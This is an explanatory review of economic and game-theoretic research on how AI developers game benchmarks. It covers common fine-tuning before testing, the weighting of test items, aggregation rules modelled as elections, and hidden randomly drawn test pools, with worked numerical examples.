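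The theorem implies that large reward gaps keep developers preparing, but two passages in the paper contradict this. One describes constant overtaking when rewards are "sufficiently flat", and the other refers to small reward gaps as the obstacle to equilibrium. Both also conflict with the paper's own discussion of rewards that decline smoothly, which it says weaken the urge to overtake.

When only the top few ranks bring a reward, developers near the cutoff have the most reason to prepare for the benchmark. If a customer shortlists the five best models, the developers in fifth and sixth place have a strong reason to prepare, while those in second and third have almost none.

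The designer can't set these rewards but can decide how finely to report ranks. *SOTA or Luck?* proposes a method for sorting models into tiers. If buyers paid attention only to tiers, a developer would gain nothing by overtaking a neighbour in the same tier. But the incentive would be stronger just below a boundary, where a small gain in score could move a model up a tier.

### How tune-before-test makes overtaking harder

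Under tune-before-test, the designer fine-tunes every model by the same amount, Δ (delta). A model whose developer has already spent effort e then scores v(θ, Δ + e). This tuning raises the score of the model ahead, so a rival must reach a higher score. By the assumption about the effort difference, the additional effort required is at least as large as before.

More tuning therefore never makes overtaking easier. If zero preparation is an equilibrium at some Δ, it is also an equilibrium at every larger Δ. The designer pays to tune every model, so its best choice is the smallest Δ that satisfies the condition for all neighbouring pairs.

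The theorem doesn't cover a designer who can do only some of the tuning required. In their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Chen and colleagues say that the protocol "reduces the benefit" of additional preparation, which suggests a gradual effect. In the example with A and B, the effect is gradual if the developers choose their efforts unpredictably. The table shows how the outcome changes as tuning raises the effort B needs to overtake A.

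| Effort B needs to overtake A | Chance that B finishes first | Average effort spent by both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 8 |
| 6 | 32% | 4 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Each additional unit of overtaking effort reduces wasted preparation by one unit. A designer who cannot eliminate preparation still gets a more accurate ranking.

To see how much tuning might affect scores in practice, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 language models of several sizes on Winogrande, a benchmark that tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. They used model size as a stand-in for capability and fitted a curve to each model's accuracy as training continued, with eight examples per training step.

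Without common tuning, 18 additional steps were enough for one model to overtake the next. After 500 steps of common tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model was at 91.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model would have needed 5,890 more steps to match it. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, changing any rank would have taken at least 384,668 more steps.

These figures come from the fitted curves, and 384,668 steps would mean about three million examples. Near a plateau, a small error in the estimated ceiling greatly changes the required effort, so the number shows only that overtaking becomes very hard. The models also differed a lot in size. On HellaSwag, one of the nine benchmarks in the study, smaller models could not catch up with larger ones, so there was nothing to deter. Chen and colleagues expect rival developers' models to be closer in capability than the ones they tested. They report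 that their assumptions hold on most of the nine benchmarks, with a few anomalies.

They also estimate how much tuning a designer needs. Let ρ (rho) be the value of moving up one rank, expressed in units of effort, and let e₀ be the effort that overtaking takes without tuning. Let γ (gamma) be the rate at which the weaker model benefits from effort, divided by the rate for the stronger one. Up to a constant factor, the required tuning is then

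Δ ≈ (ρ / e₀)^γ.

For the pair of Qwen models that is hardest to stabilise, e₀ and γ are estimated at 13.7 and 0.33. If moving up is worth 1,000 units of effort, the required tuning is (1000 / 13.7)^0.33, or about 4 units. These estimates are rough, because the smallest overtaking effort on the plotted curves is 18, not 13.7.

The assumed value of 1,000 seems low for a company whose investors follow the leaderboard. Raising it to a million increases the required tuning to only about 40 units, which is still a small amount. The formula is much more sensitive to γ. Two rival models of similar capability probably benefit from practice at similar rates, which would put γ close to 1. With γ at 0.9 and a rank worth a million units, the designer would need about 24,000 units. The designer therefore needs the least tuning when the stronger model also learns much faster, which may not be the case among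 leading developers' models.

The formula v(θ, Δ + e) also treats the developer's effort and the designer's tuning as the same thing, which is reasonable if both consist of similar practice examples. But a developer may have found a trick that models don't learn from the common training data, such as a way to exploit the scoring program, and tuning every model on that data would not remove that developer's advantage. Chen and colleagues add that tuning costs money and may blur the difference between a model's general ability and its ability to adapt during the evaluation. Their argument is about incentives, and the evidence that tuning makes real models' rankings more consistent comes from separate experiments.

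### When effort raises capability

Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes that capability is fixed and that all effort is gaming, so it shows only how a designer can obtain a correct ranking and reduce wasted effort. It gives no reason to expect developers to use the saved effort to make models more capable. The theorem also assumes that each developer enters only one model, whereas *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* studies developers who enter several to improve their chances.

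*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which all effort goes into improving the model. Each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics to maximise its win rate. The win rate is the chance that its model beats a rival's, averaged over rivals and over categories that the evaluator weights. It rises smoothly with capability, so a tiny lead gives only slightly more than a 50% chance of winning.

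This smoothness makes it easier for the competition to reach an equilibrium. Raman and colleagues prove that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists when the returns to investment diminish quickly enough. For example, if capability in each category equals a × log(1 + investment) and the chance of winning follows the logistic formula used in chess-style ratings, their condition holds whenever a is at most 1. Developers in such an equilibrium can build different models. In one example with two equally weighted capabilities, each developer is four times as productive as the other in one capability and invests only in that one.

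Raman and colleagues compared the theory with ratings of 422 models on LM Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models narrowed by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Developers improved most in the categories where they had been furthest behind. Each additional 10 points of gap in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The ratings can't be used to distinguish real improvement from gaming, and Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused these patterns.

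If the models really are converging, however, Chen and colleagues' condition becomes harder to meet. A small amount of preparation can move a model past several close rivals, while the reward for a high rank may be as large as ever. Competition that succeeds in improving capability can therefore strengthen the incentive to game the leaderboard.

### Creative and mechanistic effort

In *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) model contestants who choose between creative and mechanistic effort, much as developers can choose between improvement and gaming. Creative effort, such as designing a new method for the problem, helps the contest's host because the result may be useful elsewhere. Mechanistic effort, such as trying many standard settings, raises only the contest score. The April 2026 version of the paper was about benchmark hacking, but by September Qiu and colleagues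 had turned it into a study of labour markets in which employers judge workers who can use generative AI.

A contestant with ability θ who puts in creative effort a and mechanistic effort b builds a model with expected score ν(a, θ) + ξ(b). Creative effort raises the score more for abler contestants, while mechanistic effort works equally well for everyone. The score that decides the ranking also depends on luck. Contestants receive a prize that depends on rank, plus a private benefit, such as a better reputation, that rises with their score. They know their own ability but not their rivals'.

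A contestant puts each additional unit of effort into whichever activity currently adds more points. Suppose creative effort adds θ points per unit, where θ is the contestant's ability, and b units of mechanistic effort add 6 × ln(1 + b) points in total. The marginal return on mechanistic effort is then 6 / (1 + b), which starts at 6 and falls as b grows. A contestant with ability 1 therefore does 5 units of mechanistic work before switching to creative work, while one with ability 3 does only 1. The table shows how they would divide the same total effort, though abler contestants might choose a different total.

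| Ability | No prize (1 unit in total) | Small prizes (3 units) | Larger, steeper prizes (6 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mechanistic | 3 mechanistic | 5 mechanistic, 1 creative |
| 3 | 1 mechanistic | 1 mechanistic, 2 creative | 1 mechanistic, 5 creative |

Qiu and colleagues define benchmark hacking as putting in more mechanistic effort, and no more creative effort, because of a contest than the same person would choose without a prize. By this definition, the contestant with ability 1 hacks when prizes are small, and the contestant with ability 3 does not. They prove more generally that contestants below some level of ability hack and the most able do not.

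Qiu and colleagues also prove that fewer contestants hack when prizes are steeper. Steeper prizes increase total effort, and once a contestant has used up the best mechanistic options, the remaining effort goes into creative work. In the table, the weaker contestant stops counting as a hacker when total effort reaches 6, because creative effort has risen from zero to 1. But mechanistic effort has also risen, from 3 units to 5. The number of hackers can therefore fall while mechanistic work increases, and Qiu and colleagues find that the least able contestants do more mechanistic work as prizes become steeper.

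The result depends on the definition of "steeper". One set of prizes is steeper than another if each step up the ranking raises the prize by at least as much as the same step in the other set. For example, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are steeper than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3. A single prize of 10 is not steeper than prizes of 4.5, 3 and 2.5, because moving from third to second adds nothing under the single prize and 0.5 under the other set. The theorem therefore can't be used to decide whether a host with a fixed budget should give everything to the winner.

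In the September version, the outcome depends on how much AI tools help with mechanistic work. If they help enough, contestants of every ability abandon creative effort, and scores no longer indicate ability. In the example, replacing the 6 in the formula with 60 would make even the contestant with ability 3 spend 19 units on mechanistic work before doing anything creative. Steeper prizes would then mostly increase mechanistic work, unless they were large enough to take contestants past that point. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend that employers change the tasks as well as the rewards, so that creative work matters more to the result.

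### Evidence from Kaggle

Qiu and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Kaggle, a platform where organisations offer prizes for solving prediction problems. The September version uses 28 contests and nearly 1,500 scripts published by contestants. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, labelled each technique in a script as creative or mechanistic, based mainly on whether any data scientist would write the same code as a default first move. A stronger model then reviewed the techniques labelled creative. It agreed in 63.2% of cases, and its label was used in the rest.

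Contestants used an average of about 13 mechanistic techniques and one creative technique. Within the same contest, experts used 0.41 more creative techniques than other contestants, but their use of mechanistic techniques did not differ detectably. Among non-experts, each creative technique was associated with a score about 0.86 percentage points higher, compared with 0.05 points for each mechanistic technique. Each creative technique appeared to help experts by a further 0.44 points, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

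These patterns fit the assumption that able people gain more from creative effort. They do not show that contests cause hacking, because nobody observed the same contestants working without a prize. The scores measure performance only on the contest's own task, so they can't show that creative solutions were more useful elsewhere. Many of the mechanistic techniques, such as rescaling data or choosing sensible settings, are ordinary good practice. They count as gaming only if the host wants new methods and has no use for a better solution to the problem at hand.

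The case for steeper prizes still rests on the theory, because the September regressions do not test whether they help. The April version tried to test this with 26 contests, counting those with three prizes or fewer as steep and treating a steady rise in a contestant's scores as a sign of creative effort. It reported that steep prizes were associated with more creative effort. However, the regression adjusted for each contest separately, and a contest's prizes are the same for everyone in it. It could therefore compare how different kinds of contestants responded to prizes, but it could not show that steep prizes increased creative effort overall.

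### Why the models disagree about steep rewards

Steep rewards cause trouble in Chen and colleagues' game and do some good in Qiu and colleagues' contest, mainly because participants can use extra effort differently. Chen and colleagues' developers can only game the benchmark, so a larger reward for overtaking leads to more waste. Qiu and colleagues' contestants can also do creative work, and a larger reward leads some of them to do more of it. The designer in Chen and colleagues' game also has a different goal, which is to make the ranking match existing capability, while Qiu and colleagues' designer wants contestants to produce better models.

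Luck also affects rank. In Chen and colleagues' game, the smallest lead in score secures the higher rank, so tiny gains that overtake a rival bring a large reward. They say their scores can be interpreted as averages over noisy results, but a real leaderboard ranks the noisy results themselves. If two models have true pass rates near 60% on a 500-item test and their luck is independent, a model that is truly one point better finishes ahead only about 63% of the time. Moving from one point behind to one point ahead therefore raises the chance of winning from 37% to 63%, whereas without luck it would rise from zero to 100%. Qiu and colleagues include this kind of luck in their contest and prove that it always has a pure-strategy equilibrium.

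Noise is a poor way to reduce competition for leaderboard rank, though, because it also makes it harder to tell which model is better. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates that a designer needs about four times as many tasks to halve the expected overstatement of the winner's score. Adding those tasks makes the ranking more accurate, but it also makes small gains from preparation more likely to raise a model's rank.

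On an AI leaderboard, the effect of steep rewards depends on whether gaming the benchmark or improving the model is the easier way to overtake a rival. Suppose B is again two points behind A, and gaining a point takes 1 unit of effort through preparation or 4 through improvement. B will overtake A by preparing, which takes 2 units, and a larger prize will only make the contest for first place more wasteful. Now suppose common tuning raises the preparation needed to overtake A to 15 units, while the improvement needed still takes 8. B will improve its model if first place is worth 10 units and do nothing if it is worth 6.

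Neither paper proves that tuning and steep rewards work together in this way, because one leaves out improvement and the other leaves out tuning. The example also assumes that improvements raise a model's tuned score as much as its original score. Developer A would probably respond by improving its own model, so the competition might never settle, but the developers would at least spend their effort on capability.

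## Theory: which test items to include and how to combine their scores

Fine-tuning every model before a test can discourage preparation, but developers will still put their effort into whatever the test covers. The designer directs that effort by choosing the items and their weights. Most benchmarks average their items, which treats a question about buoyancy and one about dog training as equally valuable.

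Weighting tasks differently in the total score could steer developers toward more useful capabilities. It could also make first place harder to reach by preparing for only a few tasks. Economists have studied the steering problem for decades, and recent research on preparing for a few tasks draws on the theory of rigged elections.

### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

Economists call the person who sets a reward the principal and the person who responds to it the agent. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test results. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so teachers may neglect what the tests leave out.

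If the principal can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best reward for a unit of effort on the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is how much effort the agent withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit it adds to the measured one. If both benefits are 1 and the agent withdraws half a unit, the best reward is 0.5. If B₂ is 3 instead, the result is −0.5, and the principal should pay a fixed wage. But when work on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the reward should exceed B₁.

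The argument assumes that agents do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. Conscientious teachers do this, and so do AI developers, because their customers notice qualities that no benchmark covers. But a benchmark designer can't offer a fixed wage, because investors and customers will reward high scores anyway. The designer can only add a test of the neglected ability, which requires knowing what the benchmark leaves out, or give less weight to the tests that draw effort away from it.

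### A formula for item weights

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues adapt this model to benchmarks. A developer divides its effort among activities such as pretraining (the initial large-scale run), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The designer publishes a weighted total of the item scores, which is a linear rule, and chooses the weights knowing how the developer will respond. The best weights are

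v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v* | The best weights, one for each item |
| w | The value to society of a gain on each item |
| M | Improvability: how much the expected score on each item rises when the designer adds weight to that item or another |
| Σ | Noise: how much each item's score varies by chance, and how far the items vary together |
| r | How strongly the developer dislikes risk |
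| ⁻¹ | The matrix inverse, which plays the role of division |

The matrix M equals AC⁻¹Aᵀ, where A records how much each activity raises each item's score, C records how quickly the cost of effort grows, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. An activity that raises the scores of two items therefore links those items in M.

For a benchmark with one item, every symbol becomes an ordinary number. Let x be the item's improvability and s the variance of its noise. A developer that puts in effort a raises its expected score by a, at a cost of a²/(2x). Its payoff is

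va − a²/(2x) − rsv²/2.

The last term is the burden of risk, which grows with the square of the weight because the weight multiplies good and bad luck alike. The developer adds effort until the reward for another unit, v, equals its cost, a/x, so it chooses a = xv. The designer counts the value of the resulting gain and subtracts the developer's cost and risk:

wxv − xv²/2 − rsv²/2.

This total is highest when wx = (x + rs)v, which gives

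v* = xw / (x + rs).

The table applies the formula with w and r both equal to 1.

| Improvability x | Noise s | Best weight | Resulting gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the ratios between weights affect a leaderboard's ranking, since doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged. If a benchmark contained one item from the first row and one from the fourth, and no activity or source of luck affected both, the first-row item should count four times as much as the fourth-row item.

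### Where gaming enters the formula

Haupt and colleagues' model does not distinguish gaming from real improvement. It credits any activity that raises an item's score, including drilling, with the item's full value w. An item that is easy to drill has a high x, so it may get a large weight.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest a repair in a footnote, where they observe that wasteful manipulation can affect the best reward exactly as noise does. Suppose the developer can also raise its score on the one-item benchmark by g through gaming, at a cost of g²/(2z), without benefiting anyone. It will choose g = zv. If there is no noise, the best weight is then

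v* = xw / (x + z),

in which z, the ease of gaming, has replaced rs. With w at 1, an item four times as easy to improve as to game should get a weight of 0.8, and an item four times as easy to game should get 0.2. But a designer who knew only how quickly scores rise with spending would see x and z added together, mistake the sum for improvability and give both items a weight of 1.

### An audit of familiar test items

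Haupt and colleagues compared real test items from OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU, HellaSwag and several mathematics benchmarks. They estimated each item's value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers how much they wanted AI to automate their tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, matched each item with up to five kinds of work, such as analysing data or scheduling.

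Only 6% of these links, weighted by importance, led to work where people welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Between 27% and 29% led to work where they wanted little or no AI. The 6% comes from Claude's labels when it imagined an AI doing the task alone. On 28 items that two people also labelled, the share leading to work where people welcomed both was 4% to 10% when the AI worked alone and 13% to 21% when it assisted a worker.

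Mathematics items did badly by this measure. Each of the 52 in a sample of 317 matched workers' wishes less well than at least one general-knowledge item. But Claude judged what kind of work an item resembles, which may differ from what a model learns when trained for that item. If practice in mathematics makes a model reason more carefully about everything, the audit greatly undervalues mathematics items. The ranking also changed considerably when GPT-5.2 replaced Claude as the judge, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.50 between the two versions.

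The cost estimates come from EvoLM, a family of research models that received different amounts of each kind of training. For each item, Haupt and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the amount of training to the model's probability of answering correctly, then converted the amounts of training into dollars.

| Cheapest way to improve the item | Share of items | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
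| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.3% | $8,500 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.4% | $104,000 |
| Pretraining | 14.3% | $250,000 |

These appear to be the costs of raising the probability of a correct answer from zero to one, so a rise of ten percentage points would cost a tenth as much. They are also long extrapolations. EvoLM's entire pool of 500,000 fine-tuning examples would cost about $100 to replace, so a cost of $8,500 assumes the straight line continues to 85 times that amount.

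The fine-tuning examples were all mathematics problems, yet the audit used them to estimate how hard it is to improve scores on items in every subject. One HellaSwag item about dogs performing tricks ranked 1,489th easiest to improve among roughly 14,900 items, but its plausible rank ranged from 194th to 13,373rd. The broad difference between kinds of training is more believable than the estimate for any single item.

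To measure noise, Haupt and colleagues compared eight copies of a model that differed only in the random choices made during training. After an adjustment for difficulty, answers to HellaSwag varied about three times as much between copies as answers to MMLU. HellaSwag's creators chose wrong answers that seemed plausible to weak models, so a slight change in a model can change its answer. MMLU looked stable partly because these small models tended to give the same wrong answers.

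Haupt and colleagues estimated costs using models with 4 billion parameters and noise using models with 410 million, far fewer than leading commercial models have. They say they can't tell whether noise would matter more or less in models of that larger size. Their measure of value covers only workers, leaving out groups such as consumers, students and scientists. They rank items separately by value, cost and noise but don't combine the rankings into a set of weights, so nobody can yet use the audit to reweight a benchmark.

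### Hard but valuable abilities

Haupt and colleagues' formula for weighting test items tends to steer developers toward items that are easy to improve by fine-tuning even more than equal weights do, although they argue that weights based on incentives would reduce this distortion. Suppose an easy item with improvability 4 and a hard item with improvability 1 are equally valuable and equally noisy, and every other quantity equals 1. With equal weights of 1, the developer improves the easy item four times as much as the hard one. The best weights under the formula are 0.8 and 0.5, which lead to gains of 3.2 and 0.5, so the easy item improves 6.4 times as much.

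The formula gives a hard item less weight only when luck affects its score and the developer is averse to risk, because a large weight would then expose the developer to a lot of risk in return for little improvement. If either condition is absent, the best weight is w, however hard the item is to improve. An item with x = 1 and s = 4 gets a weight of 0.2 if its value is 1, and 0.8 if its value is 4.

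A designer can also protect a hard ability by testing it with more items. Averaging four similar items with independent noise would reduce the noise variance from 4 to 1 and raise the group's best weight from 0.2 to 0.5. Sixteen items would raise it to 0.8. Adding items only reduces luck that affects each item separately, and a lucky training run may raise all sixteen scores together.

The formula is less reliable for abilities that nobody yet knows how to improve. Improvability depends on today's methods, so an ability that no current method improves has x = 0 and gets no weight. A developer who invented a method that worked would then gain nothing on the benchmark. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered their model best suited to pay over short periods, such as a month or a year. If a benchmark is meant to guide research for longer than that, its designer should give such abilities more weight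 than the formula does.

### More than one developer

The main model has a single developer whose reward rises steadily with its score. In an extension, Haupt and colleagues let two identical developers compete for a prize that goes to the higher scorer. The formula has the same form, but in place of r it uses a number that depends on the size of the prize and can be negative.

For example, suppose two items are equally valuable and equally easy to improve, with all these quantities set to 1, but have noise variances of 1 and 4. If winning is worth 2.3 units more than losing, the precise item should count 1.6 times as much as the noisy one, but if winning is worth 6.2 units more, the noisy item should count 1.5 times as much as the precise one. The noisy item should count more in the second case because a large prize makes both developers spend more than the improvement is worth, and a noisier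 score reduces their incentive to overspend. The calculation ignores the harm of ranking models wrongly, because the two developers build equally good models.

As Raman and colleagues assume, real developers differ in what they can improve easily. Each therefore has its own M, so no single set of weights is best for all of them.

### Tasks as voters

An election rule combines voters' rankings of candidates into one result, and a benchmark with several tasks similarly combines rankings of models. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats tasks as voters and models as candidates. A developer that trains its model on a task's test data is then like a campaigner who bribes a voter to move one candidate to the top of the ballot and leave the others in their original order. Election theorists call this shift bribery.

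How hard it is to rig the result depends on the aggregation rule, the formula that turns scores on many tasks into one ranking. A benchmark can rank models by the arithmetic mean or median of their scores. It can also use mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on each task, averaged across tasks. Under pairwise majority, a model beats a rival if it does at least as well on at least half the tasks.

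Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, but this offers little protection in practice. Their exact calculations for thousands of models and all the statistical tests took no more than two hours in total on a laptop. When every task costs the same to train on, a fast method can find a set with at most one task more than 1.5 times the minimum, so if ten tasks are enough, it needs no more than 16. A developer could also train on every task without calculating anything. NP-hardness would hinder only a developer that insisted on the exact minimum for a benchmark with very many tasks.

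### How many tasks it takes to reach first place

The number of tasks a developer has to train on to reach first place is a more useful measure of protection. Gordienko and colleagues calculated this number for each of 22 models on MMLU, which has 57 subjects, and each of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged. The table gives the median across models.

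| Aggregation rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A typical model starts far from first place, but the developers with the most to gain from cheating are probably those whose models are already close. Among the quarter of models with the highest average scores, the median number of MMLU subjects needed to reach first place was 21 under mean win rate and 6.5 under the arithmetic mean. On BIG-Bench Hard, the medians were 18 tasks under mean win rate and 9 under the arithmetic mean. Mean win rate was still harder to rig, but strong models needed far fewer tasks than typical ones under either rule.

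An invented example shows why the two rules respond so differently. Models P, Q and R take four tasks. R's developer then trains on the fourth, which raises R's score on that task from 30 to 100.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean before | Mean after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 72 | 68 | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 87.5% | 75% |
| Q | 66 | 70 | 69 | 63 | 67 | 67 | 62.5% | 50% |
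| R | 60 | 64 | 62 | 30, then 100 | 54 | 71.5 | 0% | 25% |

R moves from last place to first by arithmetic mean but stays last by mean win rate, because it wins only one task and still loses the other three. Under mean win rate, a score of 100 on that task counts no more than a score of 66 would. R's developer would have to train on three of the four tasks to reach first place by that measure.

### What mean win rate gives up

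The advantage of mean win rate depends on the assumption that improving on a task takes developers the same effort, however large the gain. Suppose model P scores 70 on all ten tasks, while model R scores 69 on nine and 40 on the other. R needs 39 more points in total to match P's mean. But if it gains just over 1 point on each of six tasks where it scores 69, it wins six of the ten tasks and leads on mean win rate.

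A developer that memorises the answers to a few tasks can gain many points on each, which raises the arithmetic mean but has little effect on mean win rate. Practising an answer format may add only a point or two on every task, but those small gains can produce many wins and so raise mean win rate. Gordienko and colleagues' results therefore apply better to contamination of a few tasks than to training on the test task in general. The researchers leave for future work the case in which larger gains are harder to achieve.

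Mean win rate also makes the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose someone adds three clones of a weak model to the example with P, Q and R, before any cheating, and each clone scores 50, 69, 50 and 20 on the four tasks. Q beats the clones on all four tasks, while P beats them on only three. Q's win rate rises to 85% and P's falls to 80%, so Q takes first place although neither model's scores have changed.

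HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, first combined results by mean win rate because its tasks used different kinds of scores, which are hard to average sensibly. In 2025, a new version, HELM Capabilities, used the mean score instead because win rates depended on which models were compared and were sensitive to small differences in scores.

Pairwise majority avoids the problem with clones, since no third model affects the comparison between P and Q. But it can fail to produce a ranking, because one model may beat a second on most tasks and the second beat a third, while the third beats the first. Gordienko and colleagues found no such cycle at the top of either benchmark. In each, one model won more tasks than it lost against every rival.

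Designers can also combine scores in ways that limit how much one inflated task raises the overall score. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines the scoring rules of two benchmarks that test how much a model speeds up existing software. GSO scores each task as pass or fail, so a speed-up beyond the required level adds nothing. SWE-fficiency gives each task a speed-up ratio, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio.

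If a model has a ratio of 1 on each of 100 tasks, its harmonic mean is 1. Even an enormous ratio on one task could raise the mean only to about 1.01, but a ratio of 0.001 on one task would cut it to 0.09. A developer therefore gains far more by fixing its model's worst failures than by inflating a few results. But the designer has to check every task carefully, because one test that wrongly fails a model could ruin its score.

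## Theory: hidden and randomly drawn tests

A scoring formula can only combine results on tasks in the benchmark, so no choice of weights rewards work on a task the designer never thought of. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for NeurIPS 2026, Truong, Wang and colleagues ask whether a designer can still encourage such work by hiding the test.

### One task from a hidden pool

Their game has a designer, a developer and a finite list of all the tasks that matter to society. Each task has a social relevance, which is its share of what people need from AI. The designer wants the model to have a high relevance-weighted average score across the whole list, but knows only some of the tasks. The developer may know others. For example, an AI company with millions of users may have private tests of abilities that no outside designer has thought to measure.

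As in other Stackelberg games, the designer moves first, announcing how it will choose and score tasks before the developer picks a model. If the designer publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer's score depends only on those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any such set, this will lead the developer to choose the wrong model in some circumstances. Their proof uses a task outside the set that is valuable enough to outweigh the rest and on which a different model does best. A published test may still work in other circumstances, because training for its tasks might also improve performance on everything else.

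Suppose instead that the designer keeps its pool of tasks secret and scores the model on one task drawn at random. The developer's best response is to maximise the model's average score, weighting each task by how likely the developer thinks it is to be drawn.

For example, coding, mathematics, translation, legal research and medical advice might matter equally, but the designer has tests only for the first three. If the designer publishes the tests, the developer trains for those three skills. If the designer hides them, a developer that thinks all five skills are equally likely to be tested trains for all five. The developer then improves at legal research and medical advice because it wrongly believes the designer might test them.

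In a single round, hidden and randomly drawn tests discourage gaming mostly because developers can't predict the task. A fixed task would create the same incentive if it were equally hard to predict. Randomness becomes more useful when developers can share what they learn about the test. In experiments with simple classification rules, *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) found that random mixtures of two rules kept their advantage when participants pooled their observations, while concealing one fixed rule did not.

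Secrecy can also discourage effort. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams to speed traps. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth 1 unit per mile to drivers. If the police hide and the fine is 20 units per mile, drivers expect to pay 2 units for each mile of speeding, so they obey the limit everywhere. If the fine is 5 units, they expect to pay only 0.5, so they speed everywhere. The police would then do better to announce where they are, since drivers would at least slow down on those 10 miles. By the same reasoning, Lazear recommends vague exams for students who learn easily and clearly defined ones for those who find learning hard.

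Truong and colleagues assume that a developer can choose any available model at no cost, so their developer never gives up in this way. This assumption fits a large AI company better than a small one, which might not prepare for any task when hundreds are possible.

### What the developer has to believe

Random testing works only as well as the developer's guesses about the pool allow. Truong and colleagues measure the designer's loss as the gap between the best achievable average score, weighted by relevance, and the score of the model that the developer chooses. They prove that

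loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π).

Here μ lists each task's social relevance, and π lists how likely the developer thinks each task is to come up. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if no task has a nonzero value in both. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task.

In the example with five tasks, each task has a relevance of 0.2. If the developer gives the tasks probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. If B is 50 points, the developer's model falls at most 20 points short of the best one.

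Suppose the developer finds out that the pool contains only coding, mathematics and translation. It gives each a probability of one third, so the distance is 0.4 and the bound is 1.6B, which is useless because the loss can never exceed B. The developer then trains for those three tasks, just as it would if the designer had published them. Random testing therefore works only if the developer is right about what society needs but does not know what the designer can test.

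The developer can also be wrong about both. If every earlier benchmark tested programming, the developer may expect programming again and train for little else, even if the designer's pool is broad. The designer could correct this belief by describing the pool's range without revealing the tasks, but Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs cannot always be measured.

A tighter final step in the proof would reduce the constant in the bound from 4B to 2B, because relevance and beliefs each add up to 1. The 1.6B in the example would then become 0.8B, which still allows a very large loss.

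### Leakage and noise

A score based on one random task depends heavily on luck. Suppose a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard deviation of its average score falls to about 6 points with 10 randomly drawn tasks and about 3 points with 40. Testing every model on the same tasks prevents some from getting an easier set than others, but a small draw can still favour one model's strengths.

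Larger draws also teach developers more about the pool. In Truong and colleagues' repeated game, the designer draws k tasks each round, and the developer sees them afterwards and updates its beliefs. They assume that the developer knows every task and starts with beliefs that match social relevance, so there is no loss at first. If |F| is the total number of tasks that matter, the loss after t rounds is at most

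4B × kt / (kt + |F|).

The fraction is the weight the developer gives to what it has seen rather than to its initial beliefs. With 400 tasks and 10 drawn each round, the developer has seen 100 draws after 10 rounds, so the fraction is 100/500 and the bound is 0.8B. In round 14, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and stops being informative. After 40 rounds, the fraction is 400/800 and the bound is 2B. If only one task were drawn per round, the bound would be 0.36B after 40 rounds.

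These figures are upper bounds, so the actual damage could be smaller. They also depend on how confident the developer is in its initial beliefs, which the proof weights as heavily as 400 observed tasks. A less confident developer would learn faster.

### Correcting the pool

If the designer keeps drawing from the same pool, the developer eventually learns what is in it. But the designer can also learn which important tasks the pool underrepresents. In each round of Truong and colleagues' extended game, the designer discovers one such gap, and is more likely to discover a larger one. It then shifts a fraction ρ of the pool's weight to tasks similar to the underrepresented one. User complaints could reveal gaps this way, since people are more likely to report severe failures.

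Correction also makes the developer's old observations less useful. With 10 tasks per round and a ρ of 0.1, the developer never has more than the equivalent of 100 current observations, however long the game lasts. The leakage bound therefore stays at 0.8B instead of rising to 2B and beyond.

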